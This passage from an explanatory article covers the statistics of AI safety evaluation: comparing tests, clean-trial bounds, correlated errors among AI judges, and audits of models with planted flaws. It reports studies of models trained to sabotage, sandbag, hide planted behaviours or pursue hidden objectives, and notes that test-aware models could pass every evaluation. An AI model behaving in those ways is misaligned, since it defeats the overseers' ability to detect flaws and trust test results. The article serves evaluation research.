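A second run of the steady test doesn't improve this guess, because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie. A second run of the intermittent test often gives an answer when the first gave none. Two runs of the intermittent test are better for every decision than two runs of the steady test. This is not true of three runs, because the third run of the steady test breaks ties. The intermittent test is better for every decision at every even number of runs, and at every odd number beyond some point.

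### The two-state theorem

Mu and colleagues found a general condition for one test to be better than another in large samples. It uses the *Rényi divergences* of a test, which the mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961. For a positive number t other than 1, the divergence of the unsafe state from the safe one is

R(t) = 1/(t − 1) × log Σₓ P(x | unsafe)ᵗ × P(x | safe)¹⁻ᵗ

Swapping the two states gives the other divergence. As t approaches 1, R(t) approaches the average log-likelihood ratio for an unsafe model. As t approaches infinity, R(t) approaches the largest log-likelihood ratio of any signal. Larger values of t give more weight to rare but strong results. The divergences of independent tests add, so n independent runs of a test have n times the divergence of one run.

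The theorem requires that no signal completely rule out either state and that the pair be *generic*, meaning that the two tests differ in both their largest and smallest likelihood ratios. Under these conditions, n runs of P are more informative than n runs of Q for every sufficiently large n if and only if P has the higher Rényi divergence in both directions at every t.

The condition is necessary because, for each t, some decision problem has a higher expected payoff when the divergence is higher. If n runs of P beat n runs of Q in all of these problems, the divergences for n runs must be higher for P, and dividing by n gives the same ranking for single runs. The proof of the converse compares how likely each test is to produce a given total of evidence. Cramér's theorem gives the rate at which the probability of an unusually large or small total shrinks as runs accumulate. If P has higher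 divergences, then with enough runs P is more likely than Q to produce strong evidence for the true state, at every threshold.

Mu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a test P that returns a score between 0 and 1. In the first state all scores are equally likely, and in the second a score s has density 1/2 + s. Test Q returns a flag with probability 1/2 in the first state and p in the second. If p = 0.625, Q is a garbling of P, because flagging P's scores above 1/2 produces flags at the same rates as Q. If p = 0.63, neither test is a garbling of the other. With equal priors, a single run of Q then identifies the state correctly 56.5% of the time, compared with 56.25% for P. But P still has the higher divergences, so if both tests are run the same, large enough number of times, P is better for every decision.

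Many runs may be needed. Mu and colleagues prove that 8b²/η³ runs are enough, where b is a limit on the size of the log-likelihood ratios and η measures the margin between the tests. With b = 1 and η = 0.1, that is 8,000 runs, though they say the bound is far from tight.

The condition about largest and smallest ratios can't be dropped. Mu and colleagues take two tests, the first of which becomes better than the second for every decision when both are repeated enough times, and add to both a very rare signal with a likelihood ratio of 100. If the signal is rare enough, the first test still has higher divergences at every t, but it never becomes better for every decision, because someone who acts only on nearly the strongest possible evidence does better with the second test at every number of runs.

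The same theorem implies that P combined with some independent test R can be better for every purpose than Q combined with R, even if P and Q are incomparable on their own. For generic pairs, such an R exists exactly when P has the higher divergences.

### Exchange rates between tests

Mu and colleagues define the *dominance ratio* of P to Q as the largest number of runs of Q that each run of P can replace in a long series, whatever the decision. It equals the smallest ratio of P's divergence to Q's, over both directions and all t.

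For C and A, this gives two exchange rates for long series. C is better for every decision if there are more than 4.1 runs of it for each run of A, and A is better for every decision if there are fewer than 1.8. Between these rates, which test is better depends on the decision. The lower rate comes from unbroken series of clean results, where each run of A adds 6.5 decibans of evidence for safety and each run of C adds 3.7. The seven runs of C needed to replace a single run of A exceed both rates because the rates apply only to long series.

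Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith proposed a weaker comparison in 2002. They rank P above Q if, for every decision with finitely many actions, P gives the higher expected payoff once both tests are run enough times. The number of runs needed may differ between decisions. The test with the lower long-run error multiplier ranks higher, so A (0.71) is better than B (0.79).

Blackwell's order doesn't rank A and B, however many times an evaluator runs them, but a person with one fixed decision should still prefer A if there will be enough runs. In the release example, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, one run of B is better than one run of A, but two runs of A lead to an expected 45 mistakes per 1,000 models, compared with 66 for two runs of B. Mu and colleagues show that if Moscarini and Smith's order also covered decisions with infinitely many actions, it would generally be the same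 as the large-sample order.

### Why three states are harder

Mu and colleagues also proposed conditions for more than two states. With three, they compare sums of the form

Σₓ P(x | state 1)ᵃ × P(x | state 2)ᵇ × P(x | state 3)ᶜ

where a + b + c = 1. The better test must have the smaller sum when all three exponents lie between 0 and 1, and the larger sum when one exponent is above 1 and the others are zero or negative. It must also have the higher average log-likelihood ratio between every pair of states. They proved that these conditions are necessary for generic pairs and conjectured that they are sufficient.

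Two counterexamples from 2026 refute the conjecture. In June, Balsubramani's *All you need is log* (2026) described a pair of three-state tests that meets all the conditions, but the first test is better for every purpose only at some numbers of runs, including two but no odd number. The conditions might still have guaranteed that the first test is better at some number of runs. In September, Liu showed that they do not, with a pair that meets the conditions but is not ranked at any number of runs. The pair is tests D and E from the earlier example. Test D flags 50% of honest agents, and 80% and 20% of the two kinds of misbehaving agent. The corresponding rates for E are 50%, 60% and 26.7%.

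Likelihood ratios show why D never becomes better for every purpose. Each signal has two, which are its probabilities under the two kinds of misbehaviour divided by its probability for an honest agent. A flag from D has ratios of 1.6 and 0.4, and no flag has ratios of 0.4 and 1.6. The product is 0.64 in both cases, so after n runs of D the two ratios for any possible result multiply to 0.64ⁿ. A flag from E has ratios of 1.2 and 0.533, which also multiply to 0.64, so n flags in a row from E give the same product, 0.64ⁿ.

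If we plot the two ratios as coordinates, all these results lie on one hyperbola. Adding noise to D averages its points, and an average of different points on this curve lies above it. To imitate n flags from E, someone with D would therefore need a result with exactly the same two ratios. If D returned m flags in n runs, equality would require

4²ᵐ = 9ⁿ

The left side has no prime factor except 2 and the right side has none except 3, so the two sides cannot be equal for any n above zero.

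The conjecture does not rule out ties that appear only in the limit, as the exponents grow. D and E have such a tie. If, for each signal, we divide the probability for an honest agent by the square root of the product of the other two probabilities, the largest value is 1.25 for both tests. Balsubramani's pair has the same kind of tie. Farooq, Fritz and colleagues (2023), in *Matrix majorization in large samples*, had already proved a version of the theorem that requires strict inequalities in these limits too, and neither counterexample affects it. It implies that adding even slight noise to E would break the tie, and enough runs of D would then be better for every purpose.

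*Multivariate majorization of continuous statistical experiments* (Haapasalo, 2026) extends the result to tests with continuous scores and derives the best long-run rate at which one test can replace another when there are several possible states. Liu also identifies cases where the original conjecture is true. In one, the state is a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether each part of a system is faulty, and each property has its own independent test.

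### What a series of clean results shows

Many safety evaluations look for a failure that should almost never happen, and report that they found none. If a model fails in a share p of independent trials, the probability of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10%, this falls below 5% at 29 trials. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a framework for deciding when to deploy an AI system, gives the corresponding upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

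1 − 0.05^(1/n)

By this formula, 29 clean trials show that the failure rate is below 10%, 299 that it is below 1%, and 2,995 that it is below 0.1%. Each tenfold reduction in the limit takes about ten times as many trials.

A confidence limit of this kind depends only on how often an unsafe model would pass. To find how much the result should change anyone's mind, an evaluator also needs to know how often an acceptable model would pass. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a model that fails at an unacceptable rate with one that fails half as often. The likelihood ratio of n clean trials is

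[(1 − unacceptable rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]ⁿ

Suppose a failure rate of 1% is unacceptable and 0.5% is acceptable. A model with the unacceptable rate passes all 299 trials 5% of the time, and one with the acceptable rate does so only 22% of the time. Passing them all therefore favours the acceptable rate by 4.5 to 1, about the same as a single clean result from test A. Someone who read "95% confidence" as odds of 19 to 1 would greatly overstate the evidence.

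The table gives the number of clean trials Kaur calculates for each purpose. In the last two rows, the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable rate.

| Purpose | 1% unacceptable | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass an unacceptable model less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Favour the acceptable rate by 10 to 1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Favour the acceptable rate by 100 to 1 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

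AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model's answers are all harmless, this is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, favouring 0.5% by 14 to 1. It is almost no evidence against a rate of 0.1%, because a model that fails that often would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. The result favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. Even 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot double the odds in favour of the acceptable rate if the unacceptable rate is below about 0.0014% and the acceptable rate is half that.

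The evidence needed to release a model depends on how common unacceptable models are and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose one model in ten is unacceptable, and releasing one is 100 times as bad as withholding an acceptable model. The evaluator should then release a model only if its test results are at least about 11 times as likely for an acceptable model as for an unacceptable one. If unacceptable models fail 0.1% of trials and acceptable models fail 0.05%, reaching that ratio takes 4,813 trials without a failure.

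A single failure can favour either the higher or the lower of two failure rates, depending on which rates are compared. One failure in 520 trials favours a rate of 0.1% over 0.05% by 1.5 to 1, which is slightly stronger than the evidence a clean series would give for the lower rate. But the same result favours 0.5% over 1% by nearly 7 to 1, because a model that fails 1% of the time would probably have failed more than once. If the question is whether a model can produce a dangerous output at all, one reproduced failure nearly settles it, while clean results provide very little evidence.

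A more discriminating test usually provides strong evidence with less effort than a longer series of weak trials. Kaur gives the illustrative example of a red-team campaign, in which experts attack a model and adapt to its answers, that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign favours safety by 9 to 1. Matching that evidence would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%. The gap between the campaign's two success rates matters more than its success rate against unsafe models alone. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failed campaigns are weaker evidence of safety than one failed campaign in the first example.

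An evaluator also has to count independent trials correctly. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the previous answers, has run one campaign, not a hundred trials. To run a second trial, the evaluator must start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. Prompts written from one template also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated prompts. If all the trials share a faulty judge, or the model conceals its behaviour whenever it detects a test, adding trials cannot raise the total evidence above a fixed limit.

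## How independent are the tests used on AI models?

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups measured dependence among AI judges, classifiers and benchmark questions, and their results seem to conflict. One study found that eight classifiers were independent, while another found that nine judges gave about as much information as two independent judges. Most of the difference comes from what each group held fixed, which was a single prompt, the right answer to a question, the question's difficulty or the ability of the model under test. A release decision depends on whether the model is safe, and tests that are independent when one of these is held fixed may still be dependent when only the model's safety is held fixed.

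### Repeated calls on one prompt

The evidence that tests are independent is strongest when the prompt is fixed. In *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026) ran eight classifiers 100 times on each of 20 items from BeaverTails, a set of user requests paired with chatbot responses. Each classifier had to decide whether the response was unsafe. Within a single prompt, the average correlation between two classifiers' answers was between −0.10 and 0.15. When the researchers pooled the answers from all 20 prompts, the correlation reached 0.69 for some pairs.

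They also tested all eight classifiers together, using the *total correlation*:

H(X₁) + … + H(X₈) − H(X₁, …, X₈)

Here H is entropy, the uncertainty of an answer in bits. The total correlation is zero exactly when the answers are independent, but an estimate from 100 calls usually comes out above zero by chance. Khalaf and colleagues therefore used a *permutation test*. They shuffled each classifier's 100 answers separately, which preserves how often it flags the response but breaks any link to the other classifiers. Repeating the shuffle gives the values expected under independence. The measured total correlation was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled values for one prompt in 20, the rate expected by chance.

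Eight yes-or-no answers have 256 possible combinations, so 100 calls can reveal only fairly strong dependence. Still, the result is plausible because each call makes its own random draws. When the prompt is fixed, two classifiers' answers can be dependent only if something outside the prompt affects both at once.

This kind of independence is of limited use to an evaluator, because fixing the prompt also fixes the right answer. To learn whether a response is harmful, the evaluator needs the probability of each verdict for harmful responses in general, and averaging over those responses brings the dependence back. Suppose half of all harmful responses are obvious, and each classifier flags 95% of them. The other half are subtle, and each classifier flags 45% of those. The overall detection rate is 70%. The chance that two classifiers both miss a harmful response is

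0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.55² = 15%

Multiplying the two classifiers' average miss rates would give only a 9% chance that both miss a harmful response. Their verdicts have a correlation of 0.30 across harmful responses, even though they are independent on any given response. Nine such classifiers would all miss a harmful response more than 100 times as often as the product of their average miss rates implies.

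Khalaf and colleagues handle this by adding a hidden trait to the state. Their model assigns each prompt probabilities over up to eight hidden types, and it treats the classifiers as independent given the type and a numerical summary of the text. They fitted it to labelled examples from seven tasks and used it to predict the correlations on new prompts. On six of the tasks, the predicted correlations were within 4% of the measured ones on average. Their system uses this model to decide which classifier to call next and when to stop. More calls do not help on prompts where most of the classifiers' answers are wrong, because they tend to reinforce the error.

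### Nine judges on the same questions

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) held the right answer fixed instead of the prompt. The judges were nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the most common label as the right answer.

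For each judge, Kohli recorded which questions it got wrong and then computed the correlation between every two judges' errors. The average was 0.391. To turn this into a number of votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics, published by Leslie Kish in 1965. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a short derivation. If each of n judges errs with probability p, and every pair of judges has correlation ρ, the variance of the share of judges who err is

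p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For m independent judges it would be p(1 − p)/m. The *effective number* is the m that makes the two equal:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For the nine judges, the effective number is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.07 to 2.31. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.6, so adding judges with the same average correlation could never raise it to three. The formula assumes that all pairs of judges are equally correlated, but a second method without this assumption gave almost the same result, 2.16.

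A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the questions, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8%. Kohli then simulated how accurate the vote would have been if the judges had been independent given the right answer and the difficulty of the question. The simulation sorted the questions into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, estimated each judge's error rates within each group, and drew each judge's vote separately from those rates. The simulated majority was right on 94% of the questions, 22 points more than the real one.

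The judges agreed unanimously on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If they had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The odds that a unanimous verdict was right were therefore about 10 to 1, instead of about 5,000 to 1.

Kohli repeated the study on three other sets of questions. SNLI has the same task with different sentences. The task in AlphaNLI is to pick the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench it is to pick the better of two chatbot answers.

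| Questions | Effective number | Majority vote | Best single judge | Predicted vote if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Rewording the MNLI prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature to 0.5 hardly changed the effective number. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

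Better ways of combining the votes helped little. On MNLI, weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the result from 72.0% to 72.2%, closing less than 1% of the gap to the prediction for independent judges. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates error rates without knowing the right answers, gave the best stable result, closing about 11% of the gap on AlphaNLI, but it did worse than a plain majority on MNLI. A method that weights judges by their correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority on AlphaNLI.

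Kohli concludes that the bottleneck is the correlation between judges, not the method of combining their votes. The table supports only part of this conclusion. By Blackwell's theorem, the nine votes together are at least as informative as any one judge's vote. Following the best judge would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench, so the votes contained a good deal of information that the combination methods did not use. Finding the best judge requires questions with known answers, but the accuracy-weighted method had those too.

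### What the effective number leaves out

The Kish formula compares the variance of a vote share, not the information the votes provide about the state. Nine coin tosses have an effective number of nine but are evidence only about the coins. Conversely, a panel with one judge that is always right is perfectly informative, however much the other judges copy each other.

The effective number of judges doesn't determine their combined accuracy, even when all the judges are equally accurate. Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 30% of the time, and every pair has uncorrelated errors. The effective number is then exactly three, but how often all three are wrong on the same question can still vary.

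| Number of judges who are wrong | None | One | Two | Three | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent judges | 34.3% | 44.1% | 18.9% | 2.7% | 21.6% |
| Never all wrong together | 37% | 36% | 27% | 0% | 27% |
| Never exactly two wrong | 28% | 63% | 0% | 9% | 9% |

In the last row, a two-to-one majority is always right, while a unanimous verdict is right only 76% of the time. Correlations between pairs of judges can't distinguish these cases, because the difference lies in how all three behave together.

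Dependence can also differ between safe and unsafe models. In the earlier example, two tests share a grader that sometimes breaks and passes everything. Among unsafe models, the two results have a correlation of 0.44, which gives an effective number of tests of 1.4. Among safe models, the correlation is 0.01 and the effective number is 2.0. The breakdowns weaken the evidence from two clean results but not from two flags, so no single effective number can correct both. An evaluator who measured dependence only on safe models, which are easier to find, would find almost none.

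The effective number of judges is still a useful warning, and Kohli suggests treating a panel's results with caution when it is less than half the actual number. But the effective number cannot replace the joint table of results, and multiplying a combined log-likelihood ratio by 2.18/9 would not in general give the right answer.

### Do shared errors come from hard questions?

Software engineers met this problem decades before language models. Ghanem and Al-Bander recount an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 programs written independently to one specification failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later theorists explained that some inputs are harder than others, so separate programs fail on the same ones even if they share no code. Similarly, separate tests can miss the same harmful responses in the earlier example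 because those responses are subtle.

Shared components are another possible cause. Suppose that with probability γ something the reviewers have in common, such as their training data, makes all of them miss a fault. Otherwise each misses it independently with probability q. The chance that all k reviewers miss the fault is

γ + (1 − γ) × qᵏ

If γ is 5% and q is 25%, one reviewer misses 29% of faults, three together miss 6.5%, and ten miss 5.0%. Adding more reviewers of the same kind can't bring the miss rate below 5%. Adding a reviewer without the shared component could, although Ghanem and Al-Bander note that even that reviewer may struggle with the same hard cases.

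Using judges from different companies helps only if the shared errors come from components that differ between companies. In Kohli's data, changing companies made little difference. Two judges from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for judges from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93.

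Kohli also ran a permutation test to see whether difficulty explained the correlation, this time shuffling each judge's errors only among questions with similar levels of human disagreement. The average correlation in the shuffled data was 0.060, and none of the 10,000 shuffles came near the observed 0.391. Human disagreement therefore explains only a small part of the dependence.

However, a question can be easy for people and hard for language models, perhaps because a misleading phrase leads most of them to the wrong answer. Shuffling errors between such questions and ordinary ones breaks up a pattern that comes from the questions themselves. The test rules out independence given human disagreement, but it doesn't show whether the judges would be independent given a better measure of difficulty. The results for fixed prompts suggest that they would be in the limiting case where each question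 is its own group.

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, measured difficulty with the models themselves. They tested 18 models from six families on 1,000 biology and psychology questions. For each pair of models, they defined a question's difficulty as the share of the other 16 models that got it wrong. They then fitted a curve for each model, giving its probability of failure at each level of difficulty. If these probabilities are p₁ and p₂ for a given question, independent models would both fail it with probability p₁ × p₂. The excess is

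(1 if both failed, otherwise 0) − p₁ × p₂

Kuai and colleagues averaged each pair of models' excess shared failures over all the questions, giving more weight to easy ones, where a shared failure is more surprising. Many pairs had a significant excess after a correction for the number of pairs tested, and the dependence was strong within model families such as Llama.

This does not necessarily contradict the small effect of family in Kohli's study. Kohli's correlations include everything that makes a question hard for models in general, which may hide the differences between families. Kuai and colleagues subtract that common part, so what remains is more specific to each pair of models. However, the subtraction also prevents their method from detecting a misconception that all 18 models share. The method counts the question as difficult and finds no unusual dependence, although a panel of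 these models would be unanimously wrong.

Kuai and colleagues also found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option significantly more often than its popularity would predict. They found this excess agreement between recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well. An earlier paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) by Elliot Kim and colleagues, covered more than 350 models. Kohli reports that these models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. Interpreting that figure requires allowing for popularity, because high agreement can come from tempting options as well as from similar models. If a question has three equally tempting wrong options, two independent models that both fail will agree a third of the time. If one of the three attracts 75% of wrong answers and the other two share the rest equally,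 they will agree 59% of the time.

Shared errors are a particular concern when one model judges another, because the judge may approve mistakes it would have made itself. Kuai and colleagues used three of the models as judges and measured how often the answers they approved were correct. Approval was less reliable for models that shared more failures with the judge, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 on a separate set of law and business questions and about 0.45 on mathematics problems.

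Part of this association may arise simply because weaker models fail more often. They have more failures to share, and a judge's approval of their answers is less reliable even when the judge has no bias towards them. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. If a model is right 90% of the time, 96% of its approved answers are correct. If it is right 60% of the time, only 82% are. When Kuai and colleagues used a residual correlation, which adjusts for difficulty and doesn't grow just because failures are more common, the association on the law and business questions fell to 0.15 and was not significant.

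Correcting for the dependence also improved accuracy very little. With three judges, a majority vote was right 84.7% of the time, and a vote weighted by accuracy was right 88.1% of the time. Adding penalties for shared failures raised the weighted vote to 88.2%.

### Questions in a benchmark

With benchmark questions, the state is usually the AI model's ability. The standard check for dependence is a statistic called Q3, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. It uses a fitted statistical model of the test, such as the three-parameter model, which gives each test-taker's probability of answering each question correctly. Subtracting this probability from the actual result, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, leaves a *residual*. Q3 is the correlation between the residuals of two questions across all test-takers. If it is well above zero, AI models that do unexpectedly well on one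 question also tend to do unexpectedly well on the other.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) computed Q3 for five benchmarks, using thousands of models from a public leaderboard. The last column gives the share of question pairs whose Q3, adjusted for the average, was above 0.20, a common threshold for concern.

| Benchmark | Subject | Average Q3 | Pairs above 0.20 |
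|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | mathematical word problems | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| HellaSwag | completing everyday scenarios | 0.004 | 1.0% |
| WinoGrande | working out what a pronoun refers to | 0.007 | 0.8% |
| ARC | school science | 0.011 | 1.1% |
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 0.011 | 2.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that independence given ability holds reasonably well. They think the few dependent pairs probably come from shared templates or overlapping topics.

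The low averages are weaker evidence than the small share of dependent pairs. The fitting procedure estimates each model's ability from the same answers, so the estimate includes anything that raises a model's results across the whole benchmark. For example, if some models saw the questions during training, their estimated ability rises and the residuals can stay close to uncorrelated. Q3 can then indicate that the questions are independent given the estimated ability, even though that estimate partly measures memorisation.

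A small average residual correlation can also matter when there are many questions. If the true average on WinoGrande were 0.007, the Kish formula would reduce its 1,045 questions to an effective number of about 126. Estimation error could easily produce an average of this size, so the calculation is only an illustration. Still, the average must be closer to zero to be negligible for a thousand questions than for nine judges. Q3 compares two questions at a time, so it can also miss dependence that appears only among three or more.

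Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, looked for dependence across benchmarks as well as within them. They used results from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, graduate-level science and following instructions. They compared six possible structures for the abilities behind the answers. The simplest had only one general ability. One of the best-fitting had a general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark.

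For each structure, the researchers calculated how much the fit would improve if the residuals of two questions were allowed to correlate, and repeated this over many random selections of questions. Some pairs of questions remained linked under every structure. All six structures also underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks were related. When the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures could still fit well, so the benchmark a question belongs to only partly explains what it has in common with other questions.

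These results are compatible with the low Q3 values because Li and colleagues summarised all the pairs within each benchmark, while Hardy and colleagues searched for particular links that no structure could remove. With thousands of models, even weak links are detectable. The models are also not independent, because many leaderboard entries are modified or merged versions of a few base models. A quirk of one popular base model can therefore appear in hundreds of entries and make two unrelated questions look connected.

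Hardy and colleagues add that even the full list of benchmark totals is not a sufficient statistic for a model's abilities if the structure with a general ability and separate benchmark abilities is right.

Some newer methods rely on the same independence assumption to grade a single answer. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) train language models with rewards based on lists of criteria, such as whether an answer to a medical question mentions a particular risk. They assume that the verdicts on different criteria are independent given the quality of the answer. But one model, GPT-5.5, gives all the verdicts, so one misreading of an answer could make several of them wrong.

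### Whole safety evaluations

None of these studies measures how whole safety evaluations depend on each other among models already known to be safe or unsafe. An evaluator needs that measurement to combine the evaluations. The BeaverTails experiment is the closest in subject, but it held individual responses fixed rather than whether the model was safe, and a safe model and an unsafe one can give the same response.

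Measuring the tests' independence directly would require a collection of models already known to be safe or unsafe. Researchers would run, for example, an expert attack, a test of honesty and a test of internal activity on each model, then compare the results separately for the safe and unsafe models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between two tests at the usual 5% level, they would need roughly 85 unsafe models. These could not all be variants of one base model, for the same reason that thousands of leaderboard entries are fewer independent cases than they seem. Testing only safe models would not be enough, as the shared-grader example shows.

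Tests used on AI models are probably not independent, because different evaluations often use the same judge models or similar prompts, and a model that recognises when it is being tested could pass all of them. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) make this problem central to their argument about using AI agents for safety research. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to establish that the next one is safe. The plan depends on an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not pursuing a hidden objective.

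Researchers can't safely find out whether an agent is dangerous by giving it the chance to cause serious harm, so they have to combine indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. According to Bowkis and colleagues, the uncertainties in this evidence are correlated because the studies share methods and assumptions and the researchers share biases. An assessment that gets these correlations wrong could be "catastrophically flawed even if no individual piece of evidence is wrong".

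Wrongly treating test results as independent can greatly overstate the evidence for safety. Suppose ten results each favour safety by 3 to 1. If they are independent, together they favour it by 59,049 to 1. Now suppose all ten rely on one assumption, such as that models behave similarly in tests and in use, and that this assumption fails for 5% of unsafe models in a way that lets them pass every test. An unsafe model then has at least a 5% chance of getting ten clean results, so the results can favour safety by at most 20 to 1.

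Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make the problem worse. Agents that share weights and training data may make more similar mistakes than human researchers, and they could produce so many studies that the connections between them become hard to trace. In other fields, later experiments and experience with real systems expose such mistakes, but an overconfident assessment of an AI agent could lead to the release of a dangerous one before anyone notices the error. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing proposals for supervising advanced AI, such as having two AI systems debate before a judge, have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

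Kohli's data give some support to the claim that AI systems make more correlated mistakes than people. Panels of ten human annotators had an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8, about twice that of the nine AI judges. But the comparison favours the humans, because Kohli defined the right answer as the one most annotators chose. The members of a panel drawn from those annotators can therefore seldom all be wrong at once, as the AI judges can. A fairer comparison would need questions whose answers don't depend on either group's opinion, and such answers are rarely available for questions about a new model's safety.

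## How can a test's error rates be estimated?

The likelihood ratio of 8 for a flag from A comes from the example's assumed detection rate of 80% and false-alarm rate of 10%. Evaluators have to measure these rates for a real test, but few AI models are known to be safe or unsafe. They can train models to have a known flaw, ask people to label a sample of responses, or infer the accuracy of several tests from how often they agree. Testing models with planted flaws comes closest to measuring the rates in the table, but such models are scarce and may differ from models whose flaws arose by accident.

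### Models with a planted flaw

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) tests the audit that Anthropic runs on new Claude models. The researchers trained three models to sabotage work at the company, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. They also included two benign models. An automated agent tested all five. A human auditor who did not know which were which then read the agent's reports and a selection of transcripts, and classified every model correctly.

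Random guessing would classify all five models correctly only once in 32 attempts, but the error rates remain very uncertain. At 95% confidence, the detection rate could be as low as 37% given three detections out of three, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 78% given no false alarms in two benign models.

The raw results give flag rates of 100% for saboteurs and 0% for benign models, which would make every flag conclusive. One way to avoid estimates of zero is to treat every value of an unknown rate as equally likely before seeing the results. After k flags in n models, the probability of a flag on the next model is then (k + 1)/(n + 2). This gives 80% for saboteurs and 25% for benign models, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 3.2.

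Uncertainty about the rates also makes repeated results dependent. Suppose an evaluator runs this audit twice on a new model, and the results would be independent if the rates were known. Two flags then have a combined likelihood ratio of 6.7 rather than 3.2² ≈ 10, because the first flag is also some evidence that the audit flags benign models more often than expected.

The error rates apply to the whole procedure, including the human. On its own, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It usually recognised sabotage in individual transcripts, but its average scores and overall summaries obscured these findings because they also covered thousands of other transcripts. False alarms are also a risk. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for models that deliberately underperform, in which the auditors at first flagged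 all three benign models. The paper warns that its ten models are too few to estimate detection rates.

A larger collection shows how much the detection rate depends on the way a flaw arose. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 flawed models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, in four ways. A model learned its behaviour from example conversations or from documents describing the behaviour, and then received weaker or stronger training not to admit it. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an examination succeeded if one of the investigator's ten guesses named the behaviour.

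Averaged over the tools, the investigator in AuditBench succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that learned from documents and had the weaker training, and 22.2% of the time on models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training. If naming the behaviour counts as a flag and the false-alarm rate is 10%, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 5.1 for the easier models and 2.2 for the harder ones. AuditBench can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate, because all 56 of its models have a flaw.

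The rate also varies with the behaviour. The table compares the investigator using chat alone with the same investigator when it could also read reports from Petri, an automated auditing tool.

| Planted behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with Petri reports |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| Deferring to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |

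The reports lowered the success rate on the first behaviour because the investigator relied on them too heavily and explored less on its own. As in the example with cyberattacks and biological weapons, a single detection rate for all unsafe models would depend on how common each behaviour is.

Even the supposedly safe models may be mislabelled. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used *Bloom*, their tool for measuring how often a model shows a chosen behaviour, to compare ordinary Claude models with versions instructed to have one of ten quirks. Bloom told them apart for nine quirks. In the transcripts for the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. If one in ten of the "safe" models used to calibrate test A were in fact unsafe, the measured false-alarm rate would be 17% instead of 10%, and the likelihood ratio of a flag would fall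 from 8 to 4.7.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, while a flaw from ordinary training may be more diffuse. If so, detection rates measured on planted flaws are too high for natural ones, and clean results on a new model are weaker evidence of safety than the table indicates.

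### Many models from one base

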